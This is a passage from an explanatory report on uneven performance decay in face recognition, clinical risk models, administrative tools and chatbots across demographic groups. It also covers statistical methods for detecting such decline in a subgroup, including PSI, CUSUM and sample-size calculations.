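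Most of that difference comes from the size of each group in the gallery, which has 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and only 10,675 West African women. NIST estimates a group's FMR by dividing its false alarm rate by its number of gallery members. By this estimate, the FMR for East Asian women was about 60 times that for Eastern European women, and the FMR for West African women was about 50 times. West African women would lose most of their apparent advantage in false alarms if an operator enrolled as many of them as East Asian women.

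NIST therefore warns that these false alarm rates don't generalise to other galleries. They are useful for comparing algorithms on the same gallery, and the algorithms differ greatly. With one algorithm, no group had more than three times the false alarm rate of Eastern European women.

A group can also receive most of the false alarms even if it is a minority in the gallery. In another of NIST's examples, a gallery has 20,000 women with an FMR of 1 in 100,000 and 80,000 men with an FMR of 1 in 10 million. The false alarm rate is about 18 per cent for women and 0.8 per cent for men. If the operator searches for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not enrolled, about 180 women and 8 men will produce false alarms.

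A group can produce many false positives without having a high false match rate (FMR). NIST (2026) expects most false positives for an iris algorithm to involve white men because they make up 68.5 per cent of the test data. With face recognition, their share would be even larger, because most false matches occur within a group. If all groups had the same FMR and never matched one another, white men would account for about 91 per cent of false matches in a population with that mix, since both the person searched for and the gallery member would have to be white men.

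The number of false alarms also depends on how many people the system checks who are not in the gallery. Almost everyone at an aircraft gate is on the passenger list, but almost nobody at a stadium checking for banned supporters is on the banned list, so nearly every visitor there could trigger a false alarm. These errors accumulate even with a small gallery and a strict threshold. NIST gives the example of a casino with 500 known cheats in its gallery, 10,000 visitors a day and an FMR of one in a million, which would produce about five false alarms a day. If the gallery and visitors all came from a group with 20 times that FMR, there would be about 100 a day.

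### Algorithms that do not follow the formula

NIST cautions that the formula can fail for algorithms that do not simply make N separate comparisons, so the gallery calculations above may be wrong for those algorithms.

Some developers adjust each score according to the other scores in the same search, a step called normalisation. In one illustration, normalisation raises a probe's highest score from 9.8 to 10.0 and lowers the next two from 6.6 to 5.0 and from 6.0 to 4.8. Other developers organise the gallery into a graph or tree so that a search can skip most comparisons.

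These methods may explain why some algorithms have an almost constant false alarm rate as the gallery grows, and they may also make the rate more even between groups. If an algorithm gives unusually high similarity scores to faces within one group, a stranger from that group will score fairly high against many gallery members. Normalisation can discount these scores and so remove part of the group's disadvantage. A passport gate cannot do this because it compares only two photographs, without a gallery.

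Grother and colleagues found that by 2019 several developers, including the French company Idemia and the Japanese company NEC, had supplied search algorithms with no detectable differences in false positives between groups. The false alarm rates of these algorithms were also roughly independent of the gallery's size. In most cases, however, the differences between groups found in one-to-one algorithms also appeared in searches.

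A false alarm rate that is even across groups in one gallery may not stay even over the next ten years. If an algorithm's scores depend on everyone in the gallery, the score for the same two photographs can change when the operator enrols other people. In that case, the operator cannot use the formula to predict how a change in the mix of users will affect false alarms, and has to test searches on a gallery that resembles the current one.

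### Accuracy and evenness

Buyers can use NIST's one-to-one tables to compare algorithms by their false non-match rate at a threshold that fixes the overall false match rate (FMR). Even the algorithm that ranks best on this measure can have a high FMR for some groups, if other groups have a low one. Grother and colleagues noted in 2019 that developers entering NIST's tests had a strong incentive to reduce false negatives overall, and said NIST planned to start reporting results in a way that would encourage equal false positive rates across groups.

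In his 2026 talk, Grother discussed an algorithm that the Chinese company CloudWalk submitted in December 2020. Its threshold was also set for an overall false match rate of 1 in 33,000, but the highest rate among the groups shown was about 1 in 150. He also noted that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates for Chinese faces, so buyers in China and India might reasonably prefer different products.

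The main reply, made by Grother and colleagues in 2019, is that better algorithms make fewer errors, so the differences between groups should shrink too. This is convincing for false non-matches. An inaccurate algorithm might reject 10 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another, a gap of 10 percentage points. If a better one rejects 0.2 and 0.6 per cent, the ratio grows from 2 to 3, but the gap falls to 0.4 points and far fewer people are turned away.

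The argument is weaker for false matches, because the operator chooses the overall FMR by setting the threshold. A better algorithm at the same overall FMR will reject fewer rightful users, but its false matches may be just as unevenly distributed. To reduce false matches, the operator has to raise the threshold, which gives up some of the reduction in false rejections.

In the bell-curve example at the start of this section, raising the threshold from 70 to 80 has the following effect:

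| Threshold | FMR for the first group | FMR for the second group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 1,500 | 22 |
| 80 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 75,000 | 47 |

The absolute gap shrinks about fiftyfold, while the ratio doubles. For a phone lock or a passport gate, the smaller gap probably matters more, since a false match is now very unlikely in either group. But a search multiplies these small rates by the size of the gallery. With 10,000 gallery members from each group, and assuming no false matches between groups, the false alarm rate at the higher threshold is 0.3 per cent for the first group and 12.5 per cent for the second. NIST gives essentially this explanation for why such small differences in FMR matter.

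An algorithm can still be both accurate and even across groups. The NEC algorithm with undetectable differences was also, on many measures, the most accurate that NIST had tested by 2019. Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* reports Idemia's 2022 claim that its one-to-one algorithm was the most even of the 100 most accurate. That algorithm ranked between fourth and ninth for accuracy in the categories listed. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) says it now leads all of NIST's mugshot search tests and is in the "top tier" for evenness of false alarms.

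These are a vendor's descriptions of its own results, but they are evidence against the idea that developers must sacrifice accuracy to treat groups equally. Buyers may also have less reason to choose on accuracy alone. Singal (2026), in *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening*, reported that the leading algorithms' scores on standard accuracy tests are converging, and that competition is moving towards demographic performance and difficult photographs. In 2019, however, Grother and colleagues found that nobody had formally specified how large a demographic difference would be acceptable in any biometric application.

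## Uneven decay in clinical, administrative and language models

A hospital risk model relies on the relation between patients' records and their outcomes in the years that supplied its training data. This reference is fixed and shared by all patients, and the hospital can't renew it for one person alone. The model stores no template of an individual patient that could age as a passport photograph does. Clinical models have the longest published records of what happens as the reference ages, partly because hospitals eventually learn the outcome, such as whether a patient came back within a month.

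### Calibration intercept and slope

Analysts judge a risk model in two ways. Discrimination is how well it ranks patients. The usual measure is the AUC (also AUROC or c-statistic), the chance that a random patient who has the outcome scores higher than a random patient who does not. Calibration is whether the predicted probabilities are right. To measure it, analysts fit a line on the log-odds scale, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)):

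logit(observed risk) = a + b × logit(predicted risk).

A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. With a slope of 1, a negative intercept means the model overestimates everybody's risk. A slope below 1 means its predictions are too extreme. *Perioperative risk scores* gives the example of a model that predicts nearly 100 per cent risk for patients of whom only 75 per cent have the event. Many analysts fix b at 1 when they estimate the intercept, which then reflects only the difference between the average prediction and the overall event rate.

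| Predicted risk | Real risk if a = −0.5, b = 1 | Real risk if a = 0, b = 0.7 | Real risk if a = −0.5, b = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.1% | 11.3% | 7.2% |
| 20% | 13.2% | 27.5% | 18.7% |
| 50% | 37.8% | 50.0% | 37.8% |
| 80% | 70.8% | 72.5% | 61.5% |

In every column, the model still ranks patients correctly by their real risk. A change in the intercept alone barely affects the AUC. A lower slope reduces it somewhat, because the real risks are closer together.

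Ward staff may notice the change before the statistician does. Suppose a team visits every patient with a predicted risk of at least 20 per cent, because the hospital judged a visit worthwhile at that level. After the change in the second column, patients at the cut-off have a real risk of only 13 per cent. The hospital would have to raise the cut-off to 29 per cent to restrict visits to patients with a real risk of at least 20 per cent.

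A model can overestimate risk in one group and underestimate it in another, and these errors can cancel completely in the overall average. Suppose a model predicts an average risk of 10 per cent in each of two groups, but the real rate is 9.5 per cent in the group with nine-tenths of the patients and 14.5 per cent in the other. The overall rate is then exactly 10 per cent, as predicted, even though the model underestimates the smaller group's risk by nearly a third.

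### Steady ranking, drifting risks

EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, shows how far calibration can drift. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* summarises its record on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6 per cent and 4.1 per cent of patients died. By the end, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6 per cent and the death rate had fallen to 2.8 per cent, so the overestimate had grown from a factor of 1.4 to 2.7.

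The formula had not changed, so its average prediction could have risen only because the patients' recorded features changed. Surgeons were operating on patients whose records indicated higher risk, yet fewer of them died. The model's predictions reflected the change in patients but not the fall in deaths among patients with the same features.

According to the same review, Sharon Davis and colleagues trained several kinds of model on 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals to predict acute kidney injury during the stay. The models' AUC stayed near 0.75 up to 2012, but all increasingly overestimated the risk as the real rate fell from 7.7 to 6.2 per cent. In Davis's thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, seven regression and machine-learning methods also kept their discrimination over time, for both kidney injury and 30-day mortality.

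Those were research models applied to old records. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems for 18 to 24 months each while clinicians were using them. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds in that time.

| System | AUC, validation → after month 6 | Slope | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on the ward | 0.82 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.71 | 0.02 → −0.36 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.69 | 0.01 → −0.41 |
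| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.85 | −0.01 → −0.17 |
| D: outcome risk from scans | 0.86 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.89 | 0.00 → −0.19 |

In the first six months, systems A and B lost only 0.01 of AUC, but their calibration slopes had already fallen to 0.88 and 0.86. Kopanitsa concludes that calibration gives the earlier warning. System D fits this conclusion less well because it had the largest loss of AUC and the smallest change in slope. It therefore makes sense for a hospital to monitor both.

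Kopanitsa also examined what changed alongside calibration. Missing inputs, such as laboratory results still pending when the model ran, had the most consistent association with a falling calibration slope. Shifts in patient demographics had almost no association, and the confidence interval included zero for all four systems. This is evidence against blaming decay on changes in the patient population, but it is weaker for models in long service, because one organisation's patients may change little in two years. The tables also report results only for whole systems, so they can't show whether calibration worsened more for some patients than for others.

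In lending, too, ranking held up while predicted probabilities became less accurate. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) tested three models on loans from a later period. The models ranked borrowers slightly better than they had on data from the original period, but their Brier scores, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, worsened by 0.047 to 0.049.

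Defaults had also become more common, which raises the Brier score by itself, so what looks like calibration drift may partly reflect the higher default rate. If a lender predicts a 10 per cent risk for every borrower, the score is 0.09 when 10 per cent default and 0.138 when 16 per cent do. Had the lender correctly predicted 16 per cent, the score would still have been 0.134. The paper therefore does not count the worse score as separate evidence that the relation between borrowers' features and default had changed.

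### A thousand tasks, one year at a time

Studies of single models may over-represent models that failed. Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, instead scanned 242 outcomes, including diagnoses, procedures and abnormal laboratory results, in the claims of more than 1.6 million people, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. For each outcome and year from 2015 to 2020, they trained one model on the previous year's data and one on the current year's, then tested both on the current year. If the newer model ranked patients clearly better, the data had changed in a way the older model did not capture. Comparing both models on the same year distinguishes an outdated model from a year in which the outcome was harder to predict.

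Of 1,010 combinations of outcome and year, 98 showed such a change in the population as a whole, and 62 of those were in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. Decay from one ordinary year to the next was therefore uncommon. However, each test compared only neighbouring years, so a slow drift could go undetected in every annual test and still add up to a large error over a decade.

The study's best-known figure is that 93 per cent of the combinations had some subgroup for which the older model did worse. This is limited evidence of uneven decay, because the method makes such subgroups easy to find. The algorithm searched for patients on whom the older model had the larger error, and it could use the outcome itself to define them. Suppose two models differ only by chance, with the newer one giving some patients slightly higher risks and others slightly lower ones. If a subgroup combines the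 higher-risk patients who fell ill with the lower-risk patients who stayed well, the newer model will do better on it, even on fresh data. The figure may therefore greatly overstate how many groups a hospital could have identified in advance.

The individual cases are more convincing. In 2019 the share of all patients who received an inpatient consultation fell by a third, from 0.52 to 0.35 per cent. Among people with congestive heart failure it fell by three-quarters, from 7.5 to 1.8 per cent, so the old model became wrong mostly for them. Ji and colleagues attribute the decline to Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, which had stopped paying for such consultations.

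In another case, laboratories switched to a different formula for kidney function, and low results began to appear under a new name. A model that correctly predicted a low result could then be scored as wrong because it predicted the result under the old name. Merging the two definitions fixed this, and the 2017 and 2018 models then performed equally well. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents SHIFT, a more recent method for finding the subgroups in which a model's performance decays most.

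### Fairness drift after surgery

*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* defines fairness drift as "differential performance drift across subpopulations", meaning that a model's performance changes faster for one group than for another. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) tracked fairness drift for ten years in *Emerging algorithmic bias*.

Davis and colleagues trained three models on operations at VA hospitals in 2013 to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The models followed the structure of a risk calculator that American surgeons use, but did not include race as an input. They then tested the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, on 1.57 million operations, and compared Black with White patients and women with men. Women's share of the operations rose from 7.6 per cent in 2013 to 11.5 per cent in 2023.

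Each model ran in two versions, one left as it was in 2013 and one recalibrated automatically whenever its calibration worsened in the population as a whole. The mortality model was recalibrated twice, the readmission model six times and the pneumonia model four times.

| Gap between groups | Unchanged model | Recalibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by race, pneumonia | Widened | Both groups improved, but the gap remained |
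| Calibration by race, all outcomes | Generally stable | Generally stable |
| Accuracy by sex, readmission | Widened | Returned to near its initial size |
| Accuracy by sex, mortality | Widened | Widened less |
| Accuracy by sex, pneumonia | Widened | No detectable effect |
| Calibration by sex, pneumonia | Narrowed | Stable, but larger than in the unchanged model in later years |

In 2013, the models were right more often for women than for men, by 9 to 12.5 percentage points. Fewer women had complications, and the models raised fewer false alarms about them. The widening gaps in accuracy therefore probably mean that men fell further behind, even though one might expect women to have suffered. But from the start, the models caught a smaller share of women's readmissions and pneumonias than of men's, by 14 and 18 points respectively.

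The racial gap in the pneumonia model is closer to the biometric pattern, in which accuracy decays faster for one group. Accuracy fell for both groups, but more for Black patients. The model had started out 1.3 points more accurate for them, so the order seems to have reversed during the decade. An auditor who approved the model in 2013 because it served Black patients at least as well would have had no reason to expect the reversal.

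The gap in pneumonia calibration between men and women narrowed because men's calibration deteriorated towards women's, which held steady. Recalibration then helped men more than women, which preserved the gap. This is unsurprising, since men accounted for about 91 per cent of the cases that triggered and shaped each correction. A correction based only on the score also makes the same adjustment for men and women with the same score, so it cannot fix opposite errors in the two groups.

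Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory. They tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, though they used a stricter significance level of 0.01. They write that recalibration somewhat reduced the sex gap in pneumonia accuracy, but their own test of this effect was not significant (p = 0.73 to 0.75). The readmission model deteriorated most in the population as a whole, yet its racial gaps stayed about the same, which shows that a model's overall performance can decline without its performance becoming less even across groups.

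### New generations, old training data

A risk model trained once may work worst for the newest arrivals, because their generation is missing from the training data. This differs from a biometric system, where the most recently enrolled people have the freshest templates.

In *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) used data on 1,057 people from a long-running study of Chicago children. They trained models on people born between 1979 and 1988 to predict arrest between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied the models to people born in the mid-1990s, who grew up as arrests were falling. A model with six classic risk factors was well calibrated for the older group but overpredicted arrests in the younger group by 89 per cent, with only about 53 arrests for every 100 predicted. A model with 35 features overpredicted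 arrests in the younger group by 56 per cent.

The six-factor model overpredicted arrests in every racial group. There were about 45 arrests per 100 predicted among white people and others, 60 among Black people and 49 among Latinos. Comparing races would have missed most of the problem, which was related to year of birth. *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories* likewise found that arrest rates changed between birth cohorts, with no significant difference in the size of the change by race or gender.

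Ranking also got worse. On average, a model trained on the older people and one trained on the younger people agreed on only 53 per cent of the younger people they placed in the highest-risk quarter. Montana and colleagues attribute this to social change, and show that models built with different methods but trained on the older group agree much more closely. But those models were all trained on the same people. Two small samples from a single generation might also have produced rather different rankings, so some of the disagreement may be sampling noise.

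Some administrative tools continue to perform well on average but treat groups differently throughout. US federal prisons use one called PATTERN to estimate the risk that prisoners will reoffend after release, which affects how quickly they can earn time off their sentences. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) applied it to 40,293 people released in fiscal year 2019 and found AUCs between 0.745 and 0.776. An Office of Justice Programs report gives 0.76 to 0.78 for people released a year earlier, and *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) gives 0.75 to 0.79 for earlier cohorts.

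PATTERN overpredicted general reoffending by Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people in the 2019 group, as it had in earlier groups. Revising the tool neither fixed nor worsened the problem. The passage of time did not cause this difference, and monitoring the AUC for a decline would never have revealed it.

Group gaps can also shrink. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited Barcelona's public employment agency, whose staff use a commercial search platform to shortlist candidates. Between 2017 and 2022, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from 6.5 to 1.3 percentage points, with no documented retraining or deliberate intervention. Overall shortlisting rates halved in the same period, from about 18 to 9 per cent. Halving both sexes' rates would have left a gap of about 3.3 points, so something else must have changed as well. It could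 have been the applicants, the vacancies, the staff or the platform, whose matching rules the vendor keeps secret. The audit had no record of how shortlisted candidates fared with employers, so it could not assess whether the right people were chosen.

### Chatbots and their new users

The population of chatbot users has changed faster than hospital patient populations. When ChatGPT launched in late 2022, about 80 per cent of its users had typically male first names, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says more women than men now use ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that by July 2025, 52 per cent had typically feminine names. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, also reports faster growth in lower-income countries.

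The trend continued in 2026. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English. Among languages with at least a million users, the shares of Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have grown by the largest percentages since July 2023. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), the share of messages sent by people over 35 rose from a year earlier in almost every country, and by more than 10 percentage points in France and Czechia. These are the company's own figures, with gender guessed from names and age reported by users, but errors in that data would not easily explain changes this large.

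Other research suggests that chatbots do not serve all these people equally well. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took questions that three language models had answered correctly in standard American English and reworded them in other varieties. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, the models still answered 84 to 92 per cent correctly in African American English and 81 to 91 per cent in Indian English. On SciQ, a set of science questions, accuracy fell by at most 2.5 points. Any rewording might have caused some of the loss, because the models started with perfect scores that included any lucky guesses. Rewording the questions in standard English would show how much.

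*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that all the models it tested did worse for users with less education, weaker English or both. For users from outside the United States, the gap was much smaller among those with more formal education. Those models are now old, and the size of the gap may have changed.

These findings suggest that mix shift could lower a chatbot's average quality unless the model improves. But nobody appears to have published a study that tracks one deployed chatbot's answer quality by user group over several years. The usage studies count people and messages without grading the answers. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), for instance, shows what different age groups ask about but not how often the replies are right. The quality studies test models at a single point in time, with questions that researchers chose.

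### Changes made by the vendor

Even if such a study existed, its results would be hard to interpret because vendors keep changing the models. The closest so far is *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), which asked language models whether to invest in a start-up, and how much. The pitch stayed the same, while the invented founder's name, pronouns and university varied.

OpenAI still offered one of the models under the same dated identifier a year later. It received the same 5,400 prompts in September 2025 and September 2026, so a change in users can't explain any difference in the results. Its preference for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the amount invested. Its preference for French names over white American ones fell from 0.30 to zero. A third run five weeks later closely matched the second.

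A joint test of all nine comparisons found a change (p = 0.005), but no single comparison passed the strictest test, which allowed for the small number of names. The preference for women went from 0.18 to 0.22 and back to 0.18, which could be ordinary variation between runs. The study therefore gives stronger evidence of a change in the overall pattern than of a change for any particular group. Facchini has no log of which model answered in 2025. The study also measures how a model treats people described in a prompt, which may differ from how well it answers people who write to it.

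Vendors also replace models outright. Two of the four models that Facchini audited in 2025 had been retired a year later, and a third could no longer be accessed in the original way. In October 2026, Google began redirecting requests that used one model's name to its successor. The preference for elite universities remained after these replacements, but its size changed.

To separate the two causes, a tester needs old and new questions as well as old and new models. The table gives invented error rates for one group of users.

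| | Questions from 2025 | Questions from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 model | 6% | 9% |
| 2026 model | 4% | 7% |

The group's error rate in service rises from 6 to 7 per cent. The newer questions raise the rate by 3 points with either model, while the newer model lowers it by 2 points on either set of questions. An operator who saw only the two rates in service might blame the update for the rise, even though the update helped.

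Davis and colleagues could make this kind of comparison because they kept their 2013 models. A company that rents a chatbot usually can't, because the vendor decides when to withdraw the old version. A company that runs a model with published weights on its own computers can keep a copy and fill in all four cells.

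## Detecting decline in a subgroup

Most of the studies described so far measured decay by counting wrong decisions, which requires labels, the right answers for past cases. Operators often do not have them. A hospital learns within a month whether a patient came back, but a passport gate logs a score and a decision for each attempt, not whether the traveller owned the passport, and a company that runs a chatbot may never learn which answers were wrong. An operator without labels has to rely on indirect signs that the model is doing worse for a group.

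### What a gate's own logs show

A passport gate's rejection rate is a good substitute for its false non-match rate (FNMR), because nearly everyone who uses the gate is the rightful owner of the passport. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 comes from an impostor and the FNMR is 2 per cent. The gate then rejects about 2.01 per cent of attempts. If the rejection rate for people over 65 later rises from about 2 to 4 per cent, the gate is very probably turning away more rightful travellers, because impostors would have to become about 200 times as common in that age group to cause the same rise.

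The same logs contain almost no information about false matches. If the FMR is 1 in 1,000, the gate lets in one impostor for every 10 million attempts. A hundredfold rise in the FMR would change the overall acceptance rate by only about 0.001 percentage points.

An operator can measure the false match rate (FMR) by comparing each traveller's photograph with other travellers' templates, since the two are known to belong to different people. But the operator has to keep the photographs long enough to run the test. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, US border authorities delete citizens' photographs after 12 hours and keep those of non-citizens for 75 years. The test would therefore be much easier to run for non-citizens than for US citizens.

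Scores just above the threshold can give an earlier warning than rejections because there are more of them. Suppose a group's genuine scores centre on 70, with a standard deviation of 10, and the threshold is 40. If the scores fall by 5 points, rejections rise from about 1 to 6 in 1,000 attempts, but the number of scores between 40 and 50 rises from 21 to 61. The number of travellers who need a second attempt is useful for the same reason. Neither figure identifies the cause, which could be ageing faces or a dirty lens.

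### The population stability index

Lenders have long used the population stability index (PSI) to check whether a model's scores have shifted since launch. The analyst divides the scores into bands and compares the share of cases in each band at launch, b_i, with the share now, a_i:

PSI = Σ (a_i − b_i) × ln(a_i / b_i).

Each band whose share has changed adds a positive amount to the PSI, and the others add nothing. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. The table applies the formula to a gate whose genuine scores were centred on 70 and are now centred on 65.

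| Score | Share at launch | Share now | Added to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 0.047 |
| 50 to 60 | 13.6% | 24.2% | 0.061 |
| 60 to 70 | 34.1% | 38.3% | 0.005 |
| 70 to 80 | 34.1% | 24.2% | 0.034 |
| Above 80 | 15.9% | 6.7% | 0.080 |

The PSI is the total, 0.23. Comparing this change with two others at the same gate, with a threshold of 50, shows how poorly the index tracks harm:

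| Change in genuine scores | PSI | FNMR |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's fall by 5 points | 0.23 | 2.3% → 6.7% |
| Everyone's rise by 5 points | 0.22 | 2.3% → 0.6% |
| Only group B's fall, by 10 points (B makes 5% of attempts) | 0.003 | 2.3% → 15.9% for B |

The PSI is almost the same whether a change helps everyone or harms everyone. Even the worst outcome for a single group barely moves the index, for the same reason that it barely moves an average error rate. The PSI for group B alone would be 0.91, so the operator needs a separate index for each group.

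Small groups create a different problem, because chance alone produces a positive PSI. When nothing has changed, a PSI that compares n recent cases with a very large sample from launch, using k bands, averages about (k − 1)/n. With ten bands and 100 cases, the average is 0.09, and the PSI has about a 35 per cent chance of exceeding 0.1. With 200 cases, the chance is about 2 per cent. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulations of 30-day monitoring periods, where the PSI gave frequent false alarms below about 200 cases. An operator who splits a month's data into many groups could easily have fewer cases than that in most of them.

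### Tests for changed inputs

Operators can also check the model's inputs, such as patients' ages or the brightness of photographs. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, compares the share of values below each cut-off at two dates and finds the largest gap. With a million records from each date, a gap of about 0.2 percentage points is statistically significant, though it would rarely matter in practice.

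A large change in an input can be harmless if the model makes little use of that input. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of published and industry sources, notes that distribution-based methods need no labels but may detect shifts that don't affect performance. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) also separates observing a change from judging whether it does harm, and lists subgroup checks as a way to find failures that overall results hide.

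Tests on inputs also miss outcome shift. In the earlier example of thieves who start making small supermarket payments, the bank's inputs may hardly change while its fraud model gets worse. No method that uses only inputs and scores can detect an outcome shift that leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged.

Some methods are designed to ignore harmless shifts. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between predictive models as the warning sign. Models that fit the old data equally well can still give different answers for unfamiliar cases, so more disagreement suggests that the deployed model is handling cases unlike those it was trained on. The researchers tested the method on standard benchmarks and a large set of hospital records, and they report few false alarms when a shift does no damage. But models trained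 on the same outdated data can also agree on a wrong answer.

A company can monitor a chatbot by having another language model grade a sample of its answers in each language. But if the grading model is weak in Burmese, it may miss the errors that Burmese speakers encounter. The company therefore needs people to check some of the grades in every language that matters.

### How many labelled cases it takes

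An operator who has labels can count errors by group. The count is informative only if it is large enough, so the rarest errors take the most data to measure.

Suppose an operator wants to be 95 per cent confident that a group's FMR is below 1 in 100,000. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false match in n independent comparisons is (1 − p)^n. That chance must be at most 5 per cent when p is 0.00001, which gives

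n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99999) ≈ 300,000.

One false match raises the number of comparisons needed to about 474,000, and two raise it to about 630,000. These figures apply to each group separately, so 50 groups would need at least 15 million comparisons.

An operator with stored photographs can form more than 300,000 pairs from 776 travellers, but those pairs are not independent. One traveller whose face the software confuses with many others could cause dozens of false matches, or the sample might by chance contain nobody like that. Forming 300,000 independent pairs, in which no traveller appears twice, would require 600,000 people. Reusing people is still worthwhile, but the operator has to allow for the repetition when calculating the margin of error.

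Detecting a large rise in a common error takes far fewer cases. The table shows three ways to test whether a group's error rate has risen from 2 to 10 per cent.

| Labelled cases in the group | Errors needed for an alarm | Chance of a false alarm if the rate is still 2% | Chance of an alarm if the rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 4 | 4% | 90% |
| 65 | 7 | 0.03% | 48% |
| 140 | 10 | 0.06% | 90% |

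So 65 cases are enough for a single test of one group. If the group makes up 5 per cent of users, the operator would need about 1,300 cases overall, on average, to collect them. Detecting a rise from 2 to 3 per cent with the same 90 per cent chance would take about 2,000 cases from the group. The calculation again assumes that cases are independent, whereas 65 attempts by the same three travellers would mostly measure how well the gate recognises those three people.

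### Testing many groups, many times

Operators usually run more than one test. If nothing changes and the days are independent, a daily test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate has a 79 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm over 30 days. Testing 50 groups once, using the first row of the table, gives an 88 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Staff who keep investigating these alarms may soon start to ignore them.

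The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable false alarm rate by the number of tests. For 50 groups and an overall rate of 5 per cent, each test can have a rate of only 0.1 per cent. With 65 cases, the operator must then wait for seven errors instead of four, as in the second row, and the chance of detecting the rise drops from 90 to 48 per cent. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* found the same trade-off in its simulations. To get back to 90 per cent, the operator needs about 140 cases from each group.

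With a control chart, the operator plots a group's error rate each month and investigates if it goes above a limit, typically three standard deviations above the starting rate. With 200 cases a month and a starting rate of 2 per cent, the limit is 5 per cent. The chart would almost certainly catch a jump to 10 per cent in the first month, but could miss a rise to 3 per cent for years.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, detects gradual decline better because it carries evidence over from one case to the next. To detect a rise in the error rate from 2 to 10 per cent, the operator adds ln(0.10 ÷ 0.02), or 1.61, to a running total for each error. For each correct decision, the operator subtracts −ln(0.90 ÷ 0.98), or 0.085, but stops at zero if the total would become negative. About 19 correct decisions therefore cancel one error. At an error rate of 2 per cent, the total tends to fall back towards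 zero. At 10 per cent, it rises by an average of 0.084 per case, so it would reach an alarm level of 5 after about 60 cases.

Checking a group after every new case also makes a false alarm more likely. A sequential test sets its limits in advance so that the overall false alarm rate stays at the intended level however often the operator checks, but it needs somewhat more evidence than a single test at a fixed date.

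### When nobody has recorded the group

These methods can be applied to individual groups only if the operator knows who belongs to each group. A passport contains the holder's sex, date of birth and nationality, but a shop camera records none of these, and many companies avoid collecting data on race or disability.

Guessing users' groups from their names, addresses or photographs can hide most of the difference in error rates between groups. Suppose group B makes up 5 per cent of users and has an error rate of 10 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for everyone else. If the guess is right 90 per cent of the time for both groups, two-thirds of the people labelled B actually belong to the other group, because it is so much larger. The measured error rate for group B is then only 3.9 per cent.

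Which groups to monitor may not be obvious either. The Federation of American Scientists says that researchers don't yet know whether race, skin tone or facial structure explains most of the difference in face recognition errors, and that Black people in the United States may have different facial features from people in East Africa.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, gives operators more room to collect this information. It lets developers and users of many AI systems process sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. The deletion rule makes it difficult to follow the same people for ten years,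 but an operator could still keep monthly counts of errors by group, provided the counts do not identify anyone.

### People who stop appearing

Live monitoring, like the NEXUS iris logs, can miss travellers who give up on a gate. The operator needs to record failed and abandoned attempts, and to check how many of the people enrolled in a given year still use the gate.

Suppose 200 people over 70 enrolled five years ago. This year 150 of them used the gate, which rejected 3, an error rate of 2 per cent. The other 50 did not come. If the gate would have recognised all of them, the rate for the whole group would be 1.5 per cent. If it would have rejected all of them, the rate would be 26.5 per cent. The true rate is probably near the lower figure if most of the 50 have stopped travelling. The operator can check this by contacting a sample of them, or by looking at whether they still cross the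 border at the staffed desks.

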